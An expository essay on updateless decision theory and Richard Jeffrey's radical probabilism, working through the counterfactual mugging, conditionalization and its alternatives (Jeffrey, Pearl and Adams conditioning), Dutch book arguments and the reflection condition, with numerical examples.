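# Radical probabilism and the fixed prior in updateless decision theory

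## Beliefs, evidence and choosing a policy in advance

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it does not know what its choices will lead to. In the standard picture, the agent has degrees of belief, which behave like probabilities, and preferences, which it can express as numbers called utilities. As it learns, it adjusts its beliefs and takes whichever action looks best according to them. In updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, the agent instead uses its initial beliefs to work out the best way to act in every situation it might meet, and it keeps to that policy whatever it learns later.

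Radical probabilism is a view about belief named by the American philosopher Richard Jeffrey. He denied that a rational person's beliefs must all come from one set of starting beliefs by a single mechanical rule, and he doubted that a rational agent needs such starting beliefs at all. An updateless agent, by contrast, lets its starting beliefs govern everything it will ever do. Whether the two views really conflict depends on how some terms are defined.

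### Credence, evidence and expected utility

A *credence* is a degree of belief in a proposition, expressed as a probability. Someone who is 80% confident of rain has credence 0.8 in rain and should have credence 0.2 in no rain, since her credences over all the possibilities should sum to 1. A *prior* is the set of credences an agent has before the evidence in question arrives. Someone about to roll a die she thinks is fair has a prior of 1/6 for each face.

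*Conditionalization* is the textbook rule for updating on evidence. When an agent learns E for certain, she replaces each credence P(A) with P(A given E). Suppose the die-roller learns only that the number is even. She drops her credences in one, three and five to zero and multiplies the rest by a common factor so that they sum to 1, which raises her credence in a six from 1/6 to 1/3. Her credences in two, four and six keep the same ratios to one another as before. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes this preservation of ratios as the essence of the rule.

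Conditionalization does not determine which prior an agent should start with. After seeing a hundred black ravens, one person who conditionalizes can become surer that the next raven is black while another becomes less sure, because they started from different priors. Bayesians disagree about which priors are permissible. Subjective Bayesians allow any prior that is internally coherent.

The usual argument for coherence uses bets. A *Dutch book* is a set of bets, each acceptable to the agent, that together guarantee a loss. Suppose an agent has credence 0.75 in a proposition and 0.30 in its negation. She considers $75 a fair price for a ticket that pays $100 if the proposition is true, and $30 a fair price for a ticket that pays $100 if it is false. If she buys both, she spends $105 and collects $100 either way.

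*Expected utility* is the average of the utilities of an action's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker who thinks there is a 60% chance of rain. Carrying an umbrella is worth 5 to her whether or not it rains, getting wet is worth 0, and walking dry with free hands is worth 10. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has an expected utility of 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she takes it.

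Finally, a *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to every situation the agent might face. "Take the umbrella if the forecast is rain, leave it if the forecast is dry" is a policy. With two possible forecasts and two possible actions, the walker has four policies to choose from. In a problem like hers, it makes no difference whether she chooses the best policy at breakfast or waits for the forecast and then chooses the best action. Updateless decision theory is interesting because in some problems it does make a difference.

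### The counterfactual mugging

The standard example comes from *Counterfactual Mugging*, a 2009 post by Vladimir Nesov on the web forum LessWrong. Omega, a perfectly honest being that can predict what people will do, tells an agent that it has just tossed a fair coin. The coin came up tails, so Omega asks the agent for $100. If the coin had come up heads, Omega would have paid the agent $10,000, but only if it predicted that the agent would hand over the $100 on tails.

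| Policy | Heads | Tails | Expected value before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if asked | +$10,000 | −$100 | $4,950 |
| Refuse if asked | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Before the toss, paying is worth 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = $4,950, and refusing is worth nothing. Once the agent knows that the coin fell tails, paying is worth −$100. The money on the heads side is out of reach, and Nesov closes the obvious exits: the deal is unique, the agent will never see Omega again, and paying changes nothing else in the world. (If Omega were a regular visitor, most people's intuition would swing towards paying, as Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued.)

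A person who knew about the game beforehand could commit herself to paying Omega. Nesov imagines her signing a contract with a third party under which she forfeits $1,000 if she ever refuses. But in his story she first hears of the game after the coin has landed, so she never had a chance to sign one.

Academic philosophers also disagree about how much that should matter. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne described cases in which standard decision theory leads agents who cannot bind themselves into disaster, one choice at a time. They held that this does not count against the theory if it happens only to such agents. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, examined what that defence implies for other debates in decision theory and concluded that philosophers should reject it.

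The two leading theories of rational choice both refuse to pay once the coin has landed. Causal decision theory rates an action by what it would bring about, and evidential decision theory rates it by how good the outcomes are likely to be given that the agent takes it. Each would have agreed to pay if asked early enough, though the details differ, as LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* explains. Picture Omega making its prediction by scanning the agent and running a simulation. A causal agent will commit to paying only before the scan, while its commitment can still influence the simulation. An evidential agent will commit at any time until it learns how the coin fell, because it treats its own choice as evidence about what the simulated copy does. (Both verdicts assume the agent does not suspect that it might itself be the simulation. If it does suspect this, either theory can end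 up paying.)

### Updateless choice

An updateless agent pays. Write P for its prior, w for a way the world might be, π for a policy, and U(w, π) for the utility the agent gets in w if it follows π. The value of a policy is then

EU(π) = Σ P(w) · U(w, π), summed over all worlds w,

and the agent adopts the policy π* for which this sum is largest. When a situation arises, it looks up what π* prescribes there and does it. In the mugging there are two worlds with prior probability 0.5 each, and the sum for paying is the $4,950 in the table (counting a dollar as a unit of utility). An agent that conditionalized on tails would have given the heads world probability zero, and the $10,000 would have fallen out of its sum.

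The *Timeline of decision theory* dates Nesov's puzzle to 19 March 2009 and Dai's proposal to 13 August. Dai's post, *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), did not yet use the word "updateless". It described a decision algorithm with preferences over how a collection of programs will run, some of which call the algorithm itself. On receiving an input, the algorithm estimates how the programs would run for each output it could return, then returns the output with the highest expected utility. It never sets the probability of some programs to zero and rescales the others.

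An updateless agent still responds to evidence, because its observations are the inputs to its policy. Dai illustrates this with an urn holding five red and five white balls. Before each draw, the algorithm must state a probability that the next ball is red, and it receives a logarithmic score for accuracy. The best policy is to announce the fraction of the remaining balls that are red, which is 5/10 at the start and 4/9 after one red ball has come out. Conditionalization gives the same numbers. The two approaches give different results when what the agent does in one situation affects its payoff in another, as paying on tails affects the payoff on heads.

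Dai's first version had a flaw, which he repaired in February 2010. It chose the best output for the input at hand, one input at a time, and so it could fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose someone tosses a coin, shows it to the agent and offers a choice between $10 and $20, but pays nothing unless a simulation of the agent that saw the other side of the coin makes the same choice. An agent that happens to expect $10 from its simulated twin will choose $10 too. An agent that compares whole policies sees that "$20 either way" beats everything else. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, set out the repaired version formally. The algorithm computes the expected utility of every mapping from inputs to outputs in a calculation that depends on no input at all, and from then on it only has to remember which mapping won. (In his notation the policy affects the probabilities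 of the various histories, where the formula above puts its effect into the utilities. For present purposes this changes nothing.)

### Why a fixed prior gives consistency, and how much

McAllister's formulation shows why an updateless agent never regrets its plan. If the agent repeats the calculation after the coin lands, it sums over the same worlds with the same weights, because nothing it has learned enters the sum. It therefore chooses the same policy, barring ties. The agent scores every later decision with the function it used at the outset, so its later judgments cannot conflict with its earlier ones.

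This consistency is guaranteed by construction, but only relative to one prior. *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability*, another LessWrong post of 2009, raises the question of where the two 0.5s in Nesov's calculation came from. The answer to the puzzle depends on them. Let q be the agent's prior probability for heads. Paying is then worth 10,000q − 100(1 − q), which is positive only if q is above 1/101, or roughly 1%. An agent that starts at q = 0.5 pays, while one that starts at q = 0.005 refuses. Both always follow their plans, so consistency doesn't favour one over the other.

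The same goes for the agent's beliefs about which predictors it will meet. A commenter under Nesov's post invented "No-mega", who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. If the agent thinks it will meet No-mega with probability p and Omega otherwise, paying Omega is worth 4,950(1 − p) and refusing is worth 10,000p. Paying is the better policy only if p is below about 0.33, so an agent with an odd prior about predictors will adopt an odd policy and follow it consistently.

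### Coherence, consistency and keeping one's rule

The phrase "consistent over time" covers at least three virtues, and an agent can have some of them without the others. Discussions of updateless choice tend to treat them as one.

An agent's beliefs are *dynamically coherent* if its credences change over time in a way that doesn't expose it to a Dutch book across the changes. In Talbott's (2001) example of a failure, an agent sells a bet on some proposition for $0.50 and later buys it back for $0.60. A side bet earns her $0.08 in that case, so she loses $0.02 overall. She also loses $0.02 in the only case where she doesn't buy the bet back. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* covers attempts to derive conditionalization from examples of this kind. Gallow stresses in *Diachronic Dutch Books & Evidential Import* that the theorems behind these attempts need substantial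 assumptions about what evidence might arrive.

An agent's choices have *dynamic consistency* when later choices carry out the plan that the agent judged best earlier. Wolfgang Schwarz's *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory* describes this as a match between the plans an agent could rationally settle on in advance and the plans it could rationally carry out step by step. Coherent beliefs do not guarantee dynamic consistency. Someone who values $100 in one week as much as $200 in two weeks will, a year ahead, much prefer to wait the extra week for the $200. Her preference for waiting fades as the date approaches, even though no uncertainty is involved and no bookmaker could exploit her credences. The conditionalizer who refuses Omega is in a similar position. Her beliefs about the coin are faultless at every moment, but she still does what she would earlier have paid to prevent.

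Not everyone accepts that she has done anything wrong. In *Against dynamic consistency*, DiGiovanni starts from the view that a person at different times is not a single decision-maker, and he doubts that rationality requires choices at one time to follow plans made at another.

An agent *keeps its rule* if it would leave its way of deciding unchanged when offered the chance to rewrite itself or build a successor. In the jargon, such an agent *tiles*. Dynamic inconsistency often gives an agent a reason to rewrite itself. For example, a causal agent that expected to meet Omega would want, before the scan, to become an agent that pays. But an agent that thinks predictors like Omega are vanishingly unlikely may have no reason to change its rule, even though it would break its plan if it met one. And an agent that always carries out its plans may still have reason to change its rule if somebody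 rewards or punishes the rule itself. Another commenter under Nesov's post gave an extreme example, a being that kills the family of anyone who is not an "Alphabetic Decision Theorist".

Jeffrey's challenge is about beliefs, and the updateless agent's fixed prior serves mainly to make choices consistent, so it is not obvious that the challenge applies. One could accept everything Jeffrey held about belief and still score policies by a fixed prior, treating the prior as part of the agent's aims. But the prior has to come from somewhere, and the expected gain of $4,950 is a reason to pay only if the agent has some reason to trust the 0.5 probabilities used to calculate it. Abram Demski, who has defended updateless choice and tried to loosen it, grants in *Open-Minded Updatelessness* on LessWrong that the theory works well in well-defined problems to which the prior gives high probability, but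 that in some senses the agent does not learn.

If an agent's credences need not come from a single prior, does it still have reason to choose its policies using one? If not, can it stay consistent over time in some other way?

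## How Jeffrey lets beliefs change without conditionalization

In *Bayesianism with a Human Face*, Jeffrey distinguishes three rules that go by Bayes's name. The first is to choose whatever has the highest expected utility, the second is to update by conditionalization, and the third is to start from one particular set of credences. Jeffrey says Thomas Bayes himself believed in all three. Jeffrey accepted the first and called himself a Bayesian because of it, but he denied that beliefs should always change by conditionalization.

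He and an updateless agent could therefore score policies in the same way and still disagree about which credences to use.

### The assumptions behind conditionalization

Jeffrey's name for the orthodox view was "dogmatic probabilism". Demski (2020), in *Radical Probabilism*, breaks it into five assumptions:

1. An agent has different beliefs at different times.
2. At any one time, its credences obey the laws of probability.
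3. Its only reasons for changing them are observations, meaning propositions that it learns.
4. Once it has observed something, it is certain of it.
5. Observing E leaves its credences conditional on E as they were. This is *rigidity*.

To derive conditionalization, let P be the agent's credences before it observes E and Q its credences afterwards. By the laws of probability, Q(A) = Q(A and E) + Q(A and not-E). The agent is now certain of E, so Q(A and not-E) is zero and Q(A and E) equals Q(A given E). By rigidity, Q(A given E) equals P(A given E). Hence Q(A) = P(A given E), which is conditionalization. By the third assumption, only observation changes a rational agent's beliefs, so all its changes of belief must have this form.

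The derivation fails without rigidity, even if the evidence is certain. Suppose the die-roller who learns that her number is even ends up with credence 1/2 in a six and 1/4 each in a two and a four. She has broken rigidity, since her credence in a six given an even number used to be 1/3. But her credences still sum to 1, as they did before, and the laws of probability only govern her credences at a single time, so she has never violated them. Jeffrey states the general result that certainty and rigidity are together necessary and sufficient for conditionalization to be correct, and he says the rule has no justification if either one fails.

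Radical probabilism keeps the first two assumptions but doesn't require the other three. An agent may still be certain of an observation and conditionalize on it, but it doesn't have to do either.

### A cloth in dim light

Jeffrey's case against requiring evidence to be certain starts with someone looking at a cloth in dim light. In Demski's retelling, she comes away 80% confident that the cloth is red. If she got there by conditionalization, she must have become certain of some proposition that brought her confidence to 80%. That proposition can't be that the cloth is red, since she is only 80% confident of that, and it is unclear what else it could be.

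The orthodox reply is that the observer can be certain of how things seemed to her, and can condition on "it appeared to me that the cloth was red". Demski presents this reply as a dialogue in which a dogmatic probabilist proposes things she could be certain of and Jeffrey objects to each. The dogmatist starts with the experience of looking at a cloth, but she isn't completely sure that it was a cloth. He then suggests that she had some experience. She can be sure of that, but it doesn't explain why she now assigns 80% to red rather than to green. He next tries the light hitting her retinas, the activity of her rods and cones, and the signal that leaves the eye. She has no detailed knowledge of any of these, and her nervous system alters the signal at every stage, so there is no obvious point at which a certain observation comes in. Jeffrey called the attempt to find one "inner-outer hocus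 pocus".

In his own essay, Jeffrey makes the point with an example from Persi Diaconis and Sandy Zabell. A listener is about to hear a recording of someone reading Shakespeare. She knows the reader is either Laurence Olivier or John Gielgud and thinks the two about equally likely. When she hears the voice, she becomes 90% confident that it is Gielgud. Jeffrey grants that definite features of the sound prompted and justified this change. But she can't describe those features in a sentence that she fully believes. The sentence would be immensely long, and she wouldn't recognize it if someone else wrote it out. Saying that the voice sounded like Gielgud leaves too much out, because it doesn't distinguish a voice that should make her 90% confident from one that should make her 70% confident. Jeffrey saw nothing irrational in this. People recognize their friends' faces and handwriting in the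 same way.

In practice, people often have no proposition about appearances to condition on. An ideal reasoner could still have one if it recorded the exact signal and already had a credence in every possible signal given every possible color. A machine's designer can partly achieve this by treating whatever the camera delivers as observed with certainty. Demski's dogmatist says he would never deliberately build an AI with uncertain observations, and Demski answers that designers also choose what other kinds of feedback a system learns from. The cloth example shows that a rational agent can do without certain evidence, but not that an agent with certain evidence is making a mistake.

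### Jeffrey conditioning

If nothing has become certain, the agent still needs some way to carry a change in one belief over to the others. Take a *partition*, which is a set of propositions E₁, E₂ and so on, exactly one of which is true. Suppose that experience changes the agent's credences in them from P(Eᵢ) to Q(Eᵢ). *Jeffrey conditioning* then gives any other proposition A the credence

Q(A) = Σ P(A given Eᵢ) · Q(Eᵢ), summed over the partition.

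The agent averages her old conditional credences using new weights. If one member of the partition gets all the weight, the formula reduces to conditionalization.

Jeffrey applies it to the question whether the reader on the recording loved the actress Vivien Leigh. The listener thinks this likely if the reader is Olivier and unlikely if he is Gielgud, say with credences of 0.9 and 0.1. Before the recording starts, her credence that the reader loved Leigh is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. Afterwards it is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. She learned nothing new about either man's feelings, so it makes sense for her to keep the two conditional credences as they were.

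As with conditionalization, the formula is correct exactly when rigidity holds, but here it must hold for every member of the partition. Several authors proved that the formula also changes the agent's credences as little as possible, on various measures of how close two sets of credences are. Jeffrey took these results to show that the measures were good ones, not to justify the rule.

Rigidity can fail even for the cloth. Konek objects in *The Art of Learning* that later learning often undercuts the support an experience gave to a belief, and that Jeffrey conditioning cannot account for this. Suppose the observer starts at 50% for red and thinks the color of the cloth is independent of whether the light bulb has a red tint. After her glance she moves to 80% and applies Jeffrey's formula to the partition "red" and "not red". Her credences in a tinted bulb given "red" and given "not red"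 both stay the same, so she still treats the tint as irrelevant to the color. If she now learns that the bulb is tinted, she will stay at 80%, when she should fall back towards 50%.

She can avoid this by using a finer partition, with a separate member for each combination of color and tint, and deciding on a new credence for each. But then she has to decide for herself the credences she wanted the formula to give her. In the extreme case, the partition is so fine that each member settles every question. Her credences conditional on its members are then all 0 or 1, rigidity holds trivially, and any change of belief counts as Jeffrey conditioning, provided that it doesn't raise a credence from zero. Jeffrey said that using such a partition is just starting over from scratch.

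### When the order of updates matters

Jeffrey conditioning can give different results depending on which update comes first. Demski shows this with two propositions, A and B, that tend to be true together. The agent assigns a probability of 30% to both being true, 20% to A alone, 20% to B alone and 30% to neither, so A and B each start at 50%.

Suppose an experience moves B to 60%. The agent multiplies the two possibilities in which B is true by 0.6/0.5 and the other two by 0.4/0.5. The figures become 36%, 24%, 16% and 24%, and A rises to 52% because of its connection with B. If another experience then moves A to 60%, she multiplies the possibilities in which A is true by 0.6/0.52 and the rest by 0.4/0.48, which raises B to 61.5%. If she sets A to 60% before B, A finishes at 61.5% instead.

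| | Start | Set B to 60%, then A | Set A to 60%, then B | Likelihood ratios, either order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 30% | 41.5% | 41.5% | 42.9% |
| B only | 20% | 20.0% | 18.5% | 19.0% |
| A only | 20% | 18.5% | 20.0% | 19.0% |
| Neither | 30% | 20.0% | 20.0% | 19.0% |
| Credence in A | 50% | 60.0% | 61.5% | 61.9% |
| Credence in B | 50% | 61.5% | 60.0% | 61.9% |

The asymmetry arises because "set A to 60%" specifies the agent's new probability for A but not how strong the evidence was. Moving A from 52% to 60% takes weaker evidence than moving it from 50% to 60%.

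Jeffrey and the computer scientist Judea Pearl both recommended specifying the strength of the evidence instead. A *likelihood ratio* of 3:2 in favor of B means that the experience was one and a half times as probable if B is true as if B is false. The agent multiplies the probabilities of the possibilities in which B is true by 3 and the others by 2, then rescales everything to sum to 100%. Starting from 50%, this takes B to 60%, as before. She then does the same for A, multiplying 36, 24, 16 and 24 by 3, 2, 3 and 2 to get 108, 48, 48 and 48, which rescale to 42.9%, 19.0%, 19.0% and 19.0%. The order of the updates makes no difference because the numbers can be multiplied in any order.

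Demski calls this method *virtual evidence*, because what the agent updates on need not be a proposition in which she had any credence. The method is useful for combining expert opinions. In his example, someone wants to know whether an ancient artefact came from Earth or from aliens. A metallurgist reports test results that favor Earth by 4:1, and an anthropologist thinks the style favors aliens by 2:1. If their evidence is independent, together they favor Earth by 2:1, so if she began with odds of 3:1 on Earth, she should move to 6:1. She can do this without knowing what tests the metallurgist ran, as long as she judges that the two opinions are independent of each other and of what she already knew. Pearl argued that this is easier to judge than rigidity.

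Treating a stated probability as the new probability of the evidence can lead to a very different conclusion from treating it as the evidence's strength. Jacobs (2025), in *Pearl's & Jeffrey's update rules in probabilistic learning*, imagines a disease that affects 10% of people. A test for it comes out positive for 90% of those who have the disease and 5% of those who don't. A doctor reads the test in bad light and is 80% sure that it is positive. Jeffrey's rule, which takes 80% as the new probability of a positive result, puts the probability of disease at 54%. Pearl's rule, which takes it as the strength of the evidence, puts the probability at 26%. Jacobs considers it unclear when to use each rule.

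Whether Jeffrey's or Pearl's figure follows depends on what the doctor means by "80% sure". If this is her final opinion about the test, after taking into account that only 13.5% of tests come out positive, Jeffrey's figure follows. But she may mean that what she saw was four times as likely to come from a positive test as from a negative one. She should then combine that ratio with the 13.5%, which leaves her only about 38% sure that the test was positive, and Pearl's figure follows.

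Updating on virtual evidence looks like ordinary Bayesian updating, except that the likelihoods come from a trained ear or an expert's report. An orthodox Bayesian takes them from her prior, which already contains a probability for each observation under each hypothesis. She could afterwards add the experience to the propositions she has credences about (superconditioning generalizes this move), but she would be choosing its likelihoods to fit an update she had already made.

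### When conditional beliefs change

Jeffrey conditioning changes the agent's credences over a partition and leaves the conditional ones alone. Sometimes the conditional ones are what changes. Bradley (2005), in *Radical probabilism and Bayesian conditioning*, argues that such a change can be basic, in the sense that it need not result from conditioning on any factual information, and he offers a rule for one kind of case. It goes by the name of *Adams conditioning*. The agent's credence in C given A changes from P(C given A) to Q(C given A), while her credence in A stays the same. Her new credence in any proposition H is

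Q(H) = P(H and A and C) · Q(C given A)/P(C given A) + P(H and A and not-C) · Q(not-C given A)/P(not-C given A) + P(H and not-A).

Suppose a doctor thinks there is a 40% chance that her patient carries a certain gene, and a 50% chance that a drug will work if he does. A colleague persuades her to raise the second figure to 80%. Her probability that he has the gene and the drug works rises from 20% to 32%, and her probability that he has the gene and the drug doesn't work falls from 20% to 8%. She still thinks there is a 40% chance that he has the gene, and she doesn't change how she divides the 60% chance that he lacks it.

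Dietrich, List and Bradley (2014), in *A Unified Characterization of Belief Revision Rules*, treat conditionalization, Jeffrey conditioning and Adams conditioning as members of one family. Under each rule, an agent adopts the new credences she has learned and otherwise changes her credences as little as possible. Conditionalization applies when she learns that an event happened, Jeffrey conditioning when she learns new probabilities for some events, and Adams conditioning when she learns new conditional probabilities.

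An agent may find that none of these fits. Igor Douven and Jan-Willem Romeijn have an example in which Harry sees his friend Sue buying a skiing outfit and can't think why. He knows she recently took an exam, and he doubts she passed. Then another friend tells him that if Sue passed, her father will take her skiing. Say Harry had credence 0.3 that she passed and 0.5 in a skiing trip given that she passed. If he treats the news as ruling out "she passed and there is no trip" and conditionalizes on that, his credence that she passed drops to 0.15/0.85, or about 0.18. Adams conditioning would leave it at 0.3. But surely it should go up, because her passing would now explain the outfit.

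Bradley thinks such failures occur because a change in a conditional belief can give someone grounds for changing an unconditional one, and vice versa. Harry's new view about what would happen if Sue passed gives him a reason to reconsider whether she did. As Demski notes, Bradley also gives a case of his own in which none of the rules seems right. Bradley concludes that the methods of conditioning are tools for exercising judgment and shouldn't be treated as valid rules of inference. An orthodox Bayesian can reply that Harry would have got the right answer by conditionalization if he had started with suitable credences about why people buy skiing outfits and what his friends might tell him. That is true, but it requires Harry to start with a very detailed prior.

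Yablo (2026) argues in *Fine-Grained Evidence* that an agent who learns that something is true often changes her view of what makes it true, and that she should then update non-rigidly. For example, someone who hears a deep voice behind a door may learn that one of two siblings is at home, and also become more confident that, if one of them is, it's the brother.

### Changing one's mind by thinking

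Demski's *fluid updates* are changes of credence that break rigidity and that the agent could not have planned in advance. In his example, someone might have decided long ago that if a UFO landed in her yard, she would believe she was hallucinating, so she has a plan for that observation. But if she saw a convincing proof that P = NP (an unresolved claim in computer science that most experts expect to be false), she might not know what to think and would need time to consider it.

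Jeffrey came to his view by removing assumptions he thought unjustified. Demski admits that he can't really imagine being interested in it for that reason alone. He is interested in *logical uncertainty*, which is uncertainty about the consequences of what one already knows. For example, the rules of arithmetic determine whether a particular hundred-digit number is prime, but a person or a computer may need a while to work it out. Along the way, a quick check might show that the number is very probably prime. The agent's credence then shifts a lot, and she wants to know how to adjust her other beliefs, even though she has observed nothing new about the outside world.

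This goes beyond anything Jeffrey proposed. He kept the assumption that credences obey the laws of probability at each moment, and an agent who fully satisfies it is already certain of every logical truth. Demski has in mind logical induction, an algorithm that Scott Garrabrant and colleagues developed. It relaxes that assumption too. It assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them as it computes longer, and at any time its probabilities obey the laws only approximately.

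Demski thinks people often change their beliefs in ways that don't look like conditionalization. They lower a credence because they have been overconfident in similar situations. They distrust one of their own arguments because similar ones have turned out wrong before. After a run of surprises, they start to doubt a hypothesis even though they can't name another that would have predicted events better.

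His most telling example comes from Yudkowsky, who imagined giving a hypothesis a prior probability of one in a quadrillion and then seeing evidence that favored it by a billion to one. Conditionalization would raise the probability to about one in a million. Yudkowsky said he would instead conclude that his prior had been wrong. He would then change his prior because of the evidence, which an updateless agent with a fixed prior never does.

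In Demski's dialogue, the dogmatist wants a formula for updating. Jeffrey declines to provide one and answers that epistemology can give useful advice without it. He still accepts that Dutch book arguments limit how an agent's credences may change over time, but those arguments don't determine how confident Harry should be about Sue's exam. An agent who wants to know what to believe next will get less help from radical probabilism than from conditionalization, at least where conditionalization applies.

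### Three claims, and what they mean for a fixed prior

Radical probabilism claims that evidence need not be certain, that updates need not be rigid, and that no starting point is privileged. An agent could accept or reject each of these claims separately.

Many Bayesians accept uncertain evidence. Huttegger (2017), in *Radical Probabilism*, opens with Jeffrey's remark that "it can be probabilities all the way down, to the roots". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some Bayesians follow Jeffrey here and still hold that some form of conditionalization is a requirement of rationality. An agent that uses only Jeffrey conditioning takes new weights from experience and everything else from its existing conditional credences, which go back to its prior. Such an agent can also be updateless without much trouble. To evaluate the policy "Buy the cloth if a glance leaves you at least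 80% confident that it's red", it needs credences about how confident its glances will leave it and how often it will be right, and a prior can include those.

Dropping rigidity does more damage, because an agent's plans for a future observation depend on its credences conditional on that observation. Take the agent that might meet either Omega or No-mega, the being that rewards people who would refuse Omega. Suppose its prior gives a 10% chance that a predictor it meets will be No-mega. Paying Omega is then worth $4,455 and refusing is worth $1,000, so it adopts the policy of paying. Later, without observing anything new, it thinks harder about what sort of being would run these games and comes to regard the two as equally likely. By its new credences, paying is worth $2,475 and refusing is worth $5,000. Paying is still the better policy under the original prior, but the agent now thinks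 the 10% was a mistake.

Radical probabilists, as Bradley summarizes their view, also deny that there is an ideal, unbiased starting point for learning about the world. Subjective Bayesians already accept a version of this, since they allow any coherent prior. But they require all of a person's later credences to come from her starting prior by conditionalization. On Jeffrey's view, an agent has credences at the start, but these don't fix all the later ones. As Demski puts it, a radical probabilist can in effect decide to have a different prior.

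Jeffrey also doubted that people have anything as complete as a prior over all possible worlds. Someone who gives A a credence of 0.3 and B a credence of 0.8 need not have a definite credence that both are true. Coherence only requires that any such credence lie between 0.1 and 0.3. If she is offered a $20 ticket that pays $100 if A and B are both true, its expected value could be anywhere from a loss of $10 to a gain of $10, and her beliefs don't determine where in that range it falls. An updateless agent that started with such incomplete credences could not rank all its policies until it had made its prior more precise, and there would be more than one coherent way to do that.

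Radical probabilism permits the agent facing Omega to change its mind, but nothing so far gives it a reason to act on 50% instead of 10%. Before it gives up its old policy, it needs some reason to think that its later credences are better than its earlier ones, because people often change their minds for the worse.

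## What keeps changing beliefs coherent over time

The philosopher of science Ian Hacking pointed out in 1967 that Bayes' theorem relates credences an agent holds at the same time. This is why the die-roller could break rigidity without violating the laws of probability. Ruling out such a change requires a further principle about how credences should change over time.

Later writers defended such a principle with arguments about betting. These arguments support conditionalization for an agent who knows in advance how she will update. They also support a weaker requirement, which applies even to an agent whose beliefs change in ways she could not have planned.

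### Betting against a known rule

David Lewis devised the best-known argument for conditionalization, and Paul Teller first published it in 1973. Suppose the die-roller has adopted a rule that breaks rigidity by raising her credence in a six to 1/2 if she learns that the number is even. A bettor who knows her rule can proceed as follows.

1. Before the roll, he buys from her, for $10, a ticket that pays $60 if the die shows a six.
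2. He also buys from her, for $10, a ticket that pays $20 if the number is odd.
3. He sells her, for $5, a ticket that pays $10 if the number is even.
4. If she learns that the number is even, he sells her, for $30, a ticket that pays $60 if it is a six.

By her own credences at the time, every price is fair. Her gains and losses are these:

| Transaction | Odd | Two or four | Six |
|---|---|---|---|
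| Sells the $60 ticket on a six for $10 | +$10 | +$10 | −$50 |
| Sells the $20 ticket on odd for $10 | −$10 | +$10 | +$10 |
| Buys the $10 ticket on even for $5 | −$5 | +$5 | +$5 |
| Buys a $60 ticket on a six for $30, if even | – | −$30 | +$30 |
| Total | −$5 | −$5 | −$5 |

In effect, the bettor pays her $20 for a $60 ticket on a six and gets his money back if the number is odd. That price matches her old conditional credence of 1/3. Once she knows the number is even, she pays $30 for an identical ticket, which leaves her $10 worse off. The small bet on an even number spreads this loss across both outcomes, so she loses $5 whether the number is even or odd.

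The bettor has to know her update rule before the roll. If she moved to 1/4 when he was expecting 1/2, she would pay only $15 for the last ticket, and he would lose $10 whenever the number was even. To exploit a fall in her credence, he would have needed to take the other side of every bet. According to *Dutch Book Arguments and Consistency*, someone who learns a fact and only then settles on new credences isn't open to a Dutch book, however she chooses them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise says the argument shows at most that an agent should not plan to update in some way other than conditionalization. Brad Armendt's similar argument for Jeffrey conditioning has the same limit.

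A formula for updating is predictable only to someone who can work out its result in time. An agent who is about to spend an hour on a hard calculation may know exactly which method she will use and still have no idea what she will believe at the end. Demski's dogmatist, who wants a formula for updating, overlooks this when he argues that any formula is predictable and that, by Lewis's argument, any predictable update must be rigid.

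### Betting on one's own future beliefs

Such an agent can still have opinions about what she will come to believe. Brian Skyrms, a philosopher who developed Jeffrey's ideas, called her situation a "black box". Her credences change between today and tomorrow, and the theory makes no assumption about what changed them.

Michael Goldstein in 1983 and Bas van Fraassen in 1984 showed that coherence still requires something of her. Write P for her credences today and Q for her credences tomorrow. The *reflection condition* is

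P(A given that Q(A) = x) = x.

If she supposes that she will have credence x in A tomorrow, then under that supposition she should have credence x in A already. It follows that her current credence is the average of the credences she might have tomorrow, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is:

P(A) = Σ x · P(Q(A) = x), summed over the possible values of x.

Suppose a juror has credence 0.5 that the defendant is guilty. She expects to read the case file tonight and end up at either 0.8 or 0.2. She must think these equally likely, because 0.5 is halfway between them. If she instead gave 0.8 a 70% chance, her expected credence would be 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62, and a bettor who knows no more than she does could exploit the gap between 0.62 and 0.5. He pays her $50 for a ticket that pays $100 if the defendant is guilty. He also charges her $62 for a ticket that pays $100 multiplied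 by her credence in guilt tomorrow. Tomorrow she collects $80 or $20 on the second ticket and is willing to spend the same amount to buy back the first. She loses $12 whichever way her credence moves and whether or not the defendant is guilty.

A juror can be open to a sure loss even if the average of the credences she expects to end up with equals her current credence. Suppose she thinks she is equally likely to end up at 0.8 or 0.2, but suspects that the file will sway her too much. Her credence in guilt is now only 0.6 given that she ends up at 0.8, and 0.4 given that she ends up at 0.2. A bettor can buy from her, for $60, a ticket that pays $100 if the defendant is guilty, with the sale void unless she ends up at 0.8. He can also sell her the same kind of ticket for $40, with the sale void unless she ends up at 0.2. If her credence rises, she will pay $80 to buy back the ticket she sold.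 If it falls, she will accept $20 for the one she bought. She loses $20 either way. If she foresees this, she should plan to stop at 0.6 or 0.4 instead.

In *Diachronic Coherence and Radical Probabilism*, Skyrms (2006) derives the reflection condition from the theory of arbitrage, which studies how traders can make riskless profits. Suppose an apple costs $1 today and an orange costs $3. Tomorrow an orange will cost $1, and an apple will cost either $1 or $2. A trader sells an orange today for delivery tomorrow, spends $2 of the proceeds on two apples and keeps the other $1. Even if apples cost only $1 tomorrow, she can sell one to buy the orange she owes and have an apple left over. She can do this because an orange costs more than an apple today, but would not under any mixture of tomorrow's possible prices. If today's prices are a mixture of tomorrow's possible prices, no riskless profit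 is possible.

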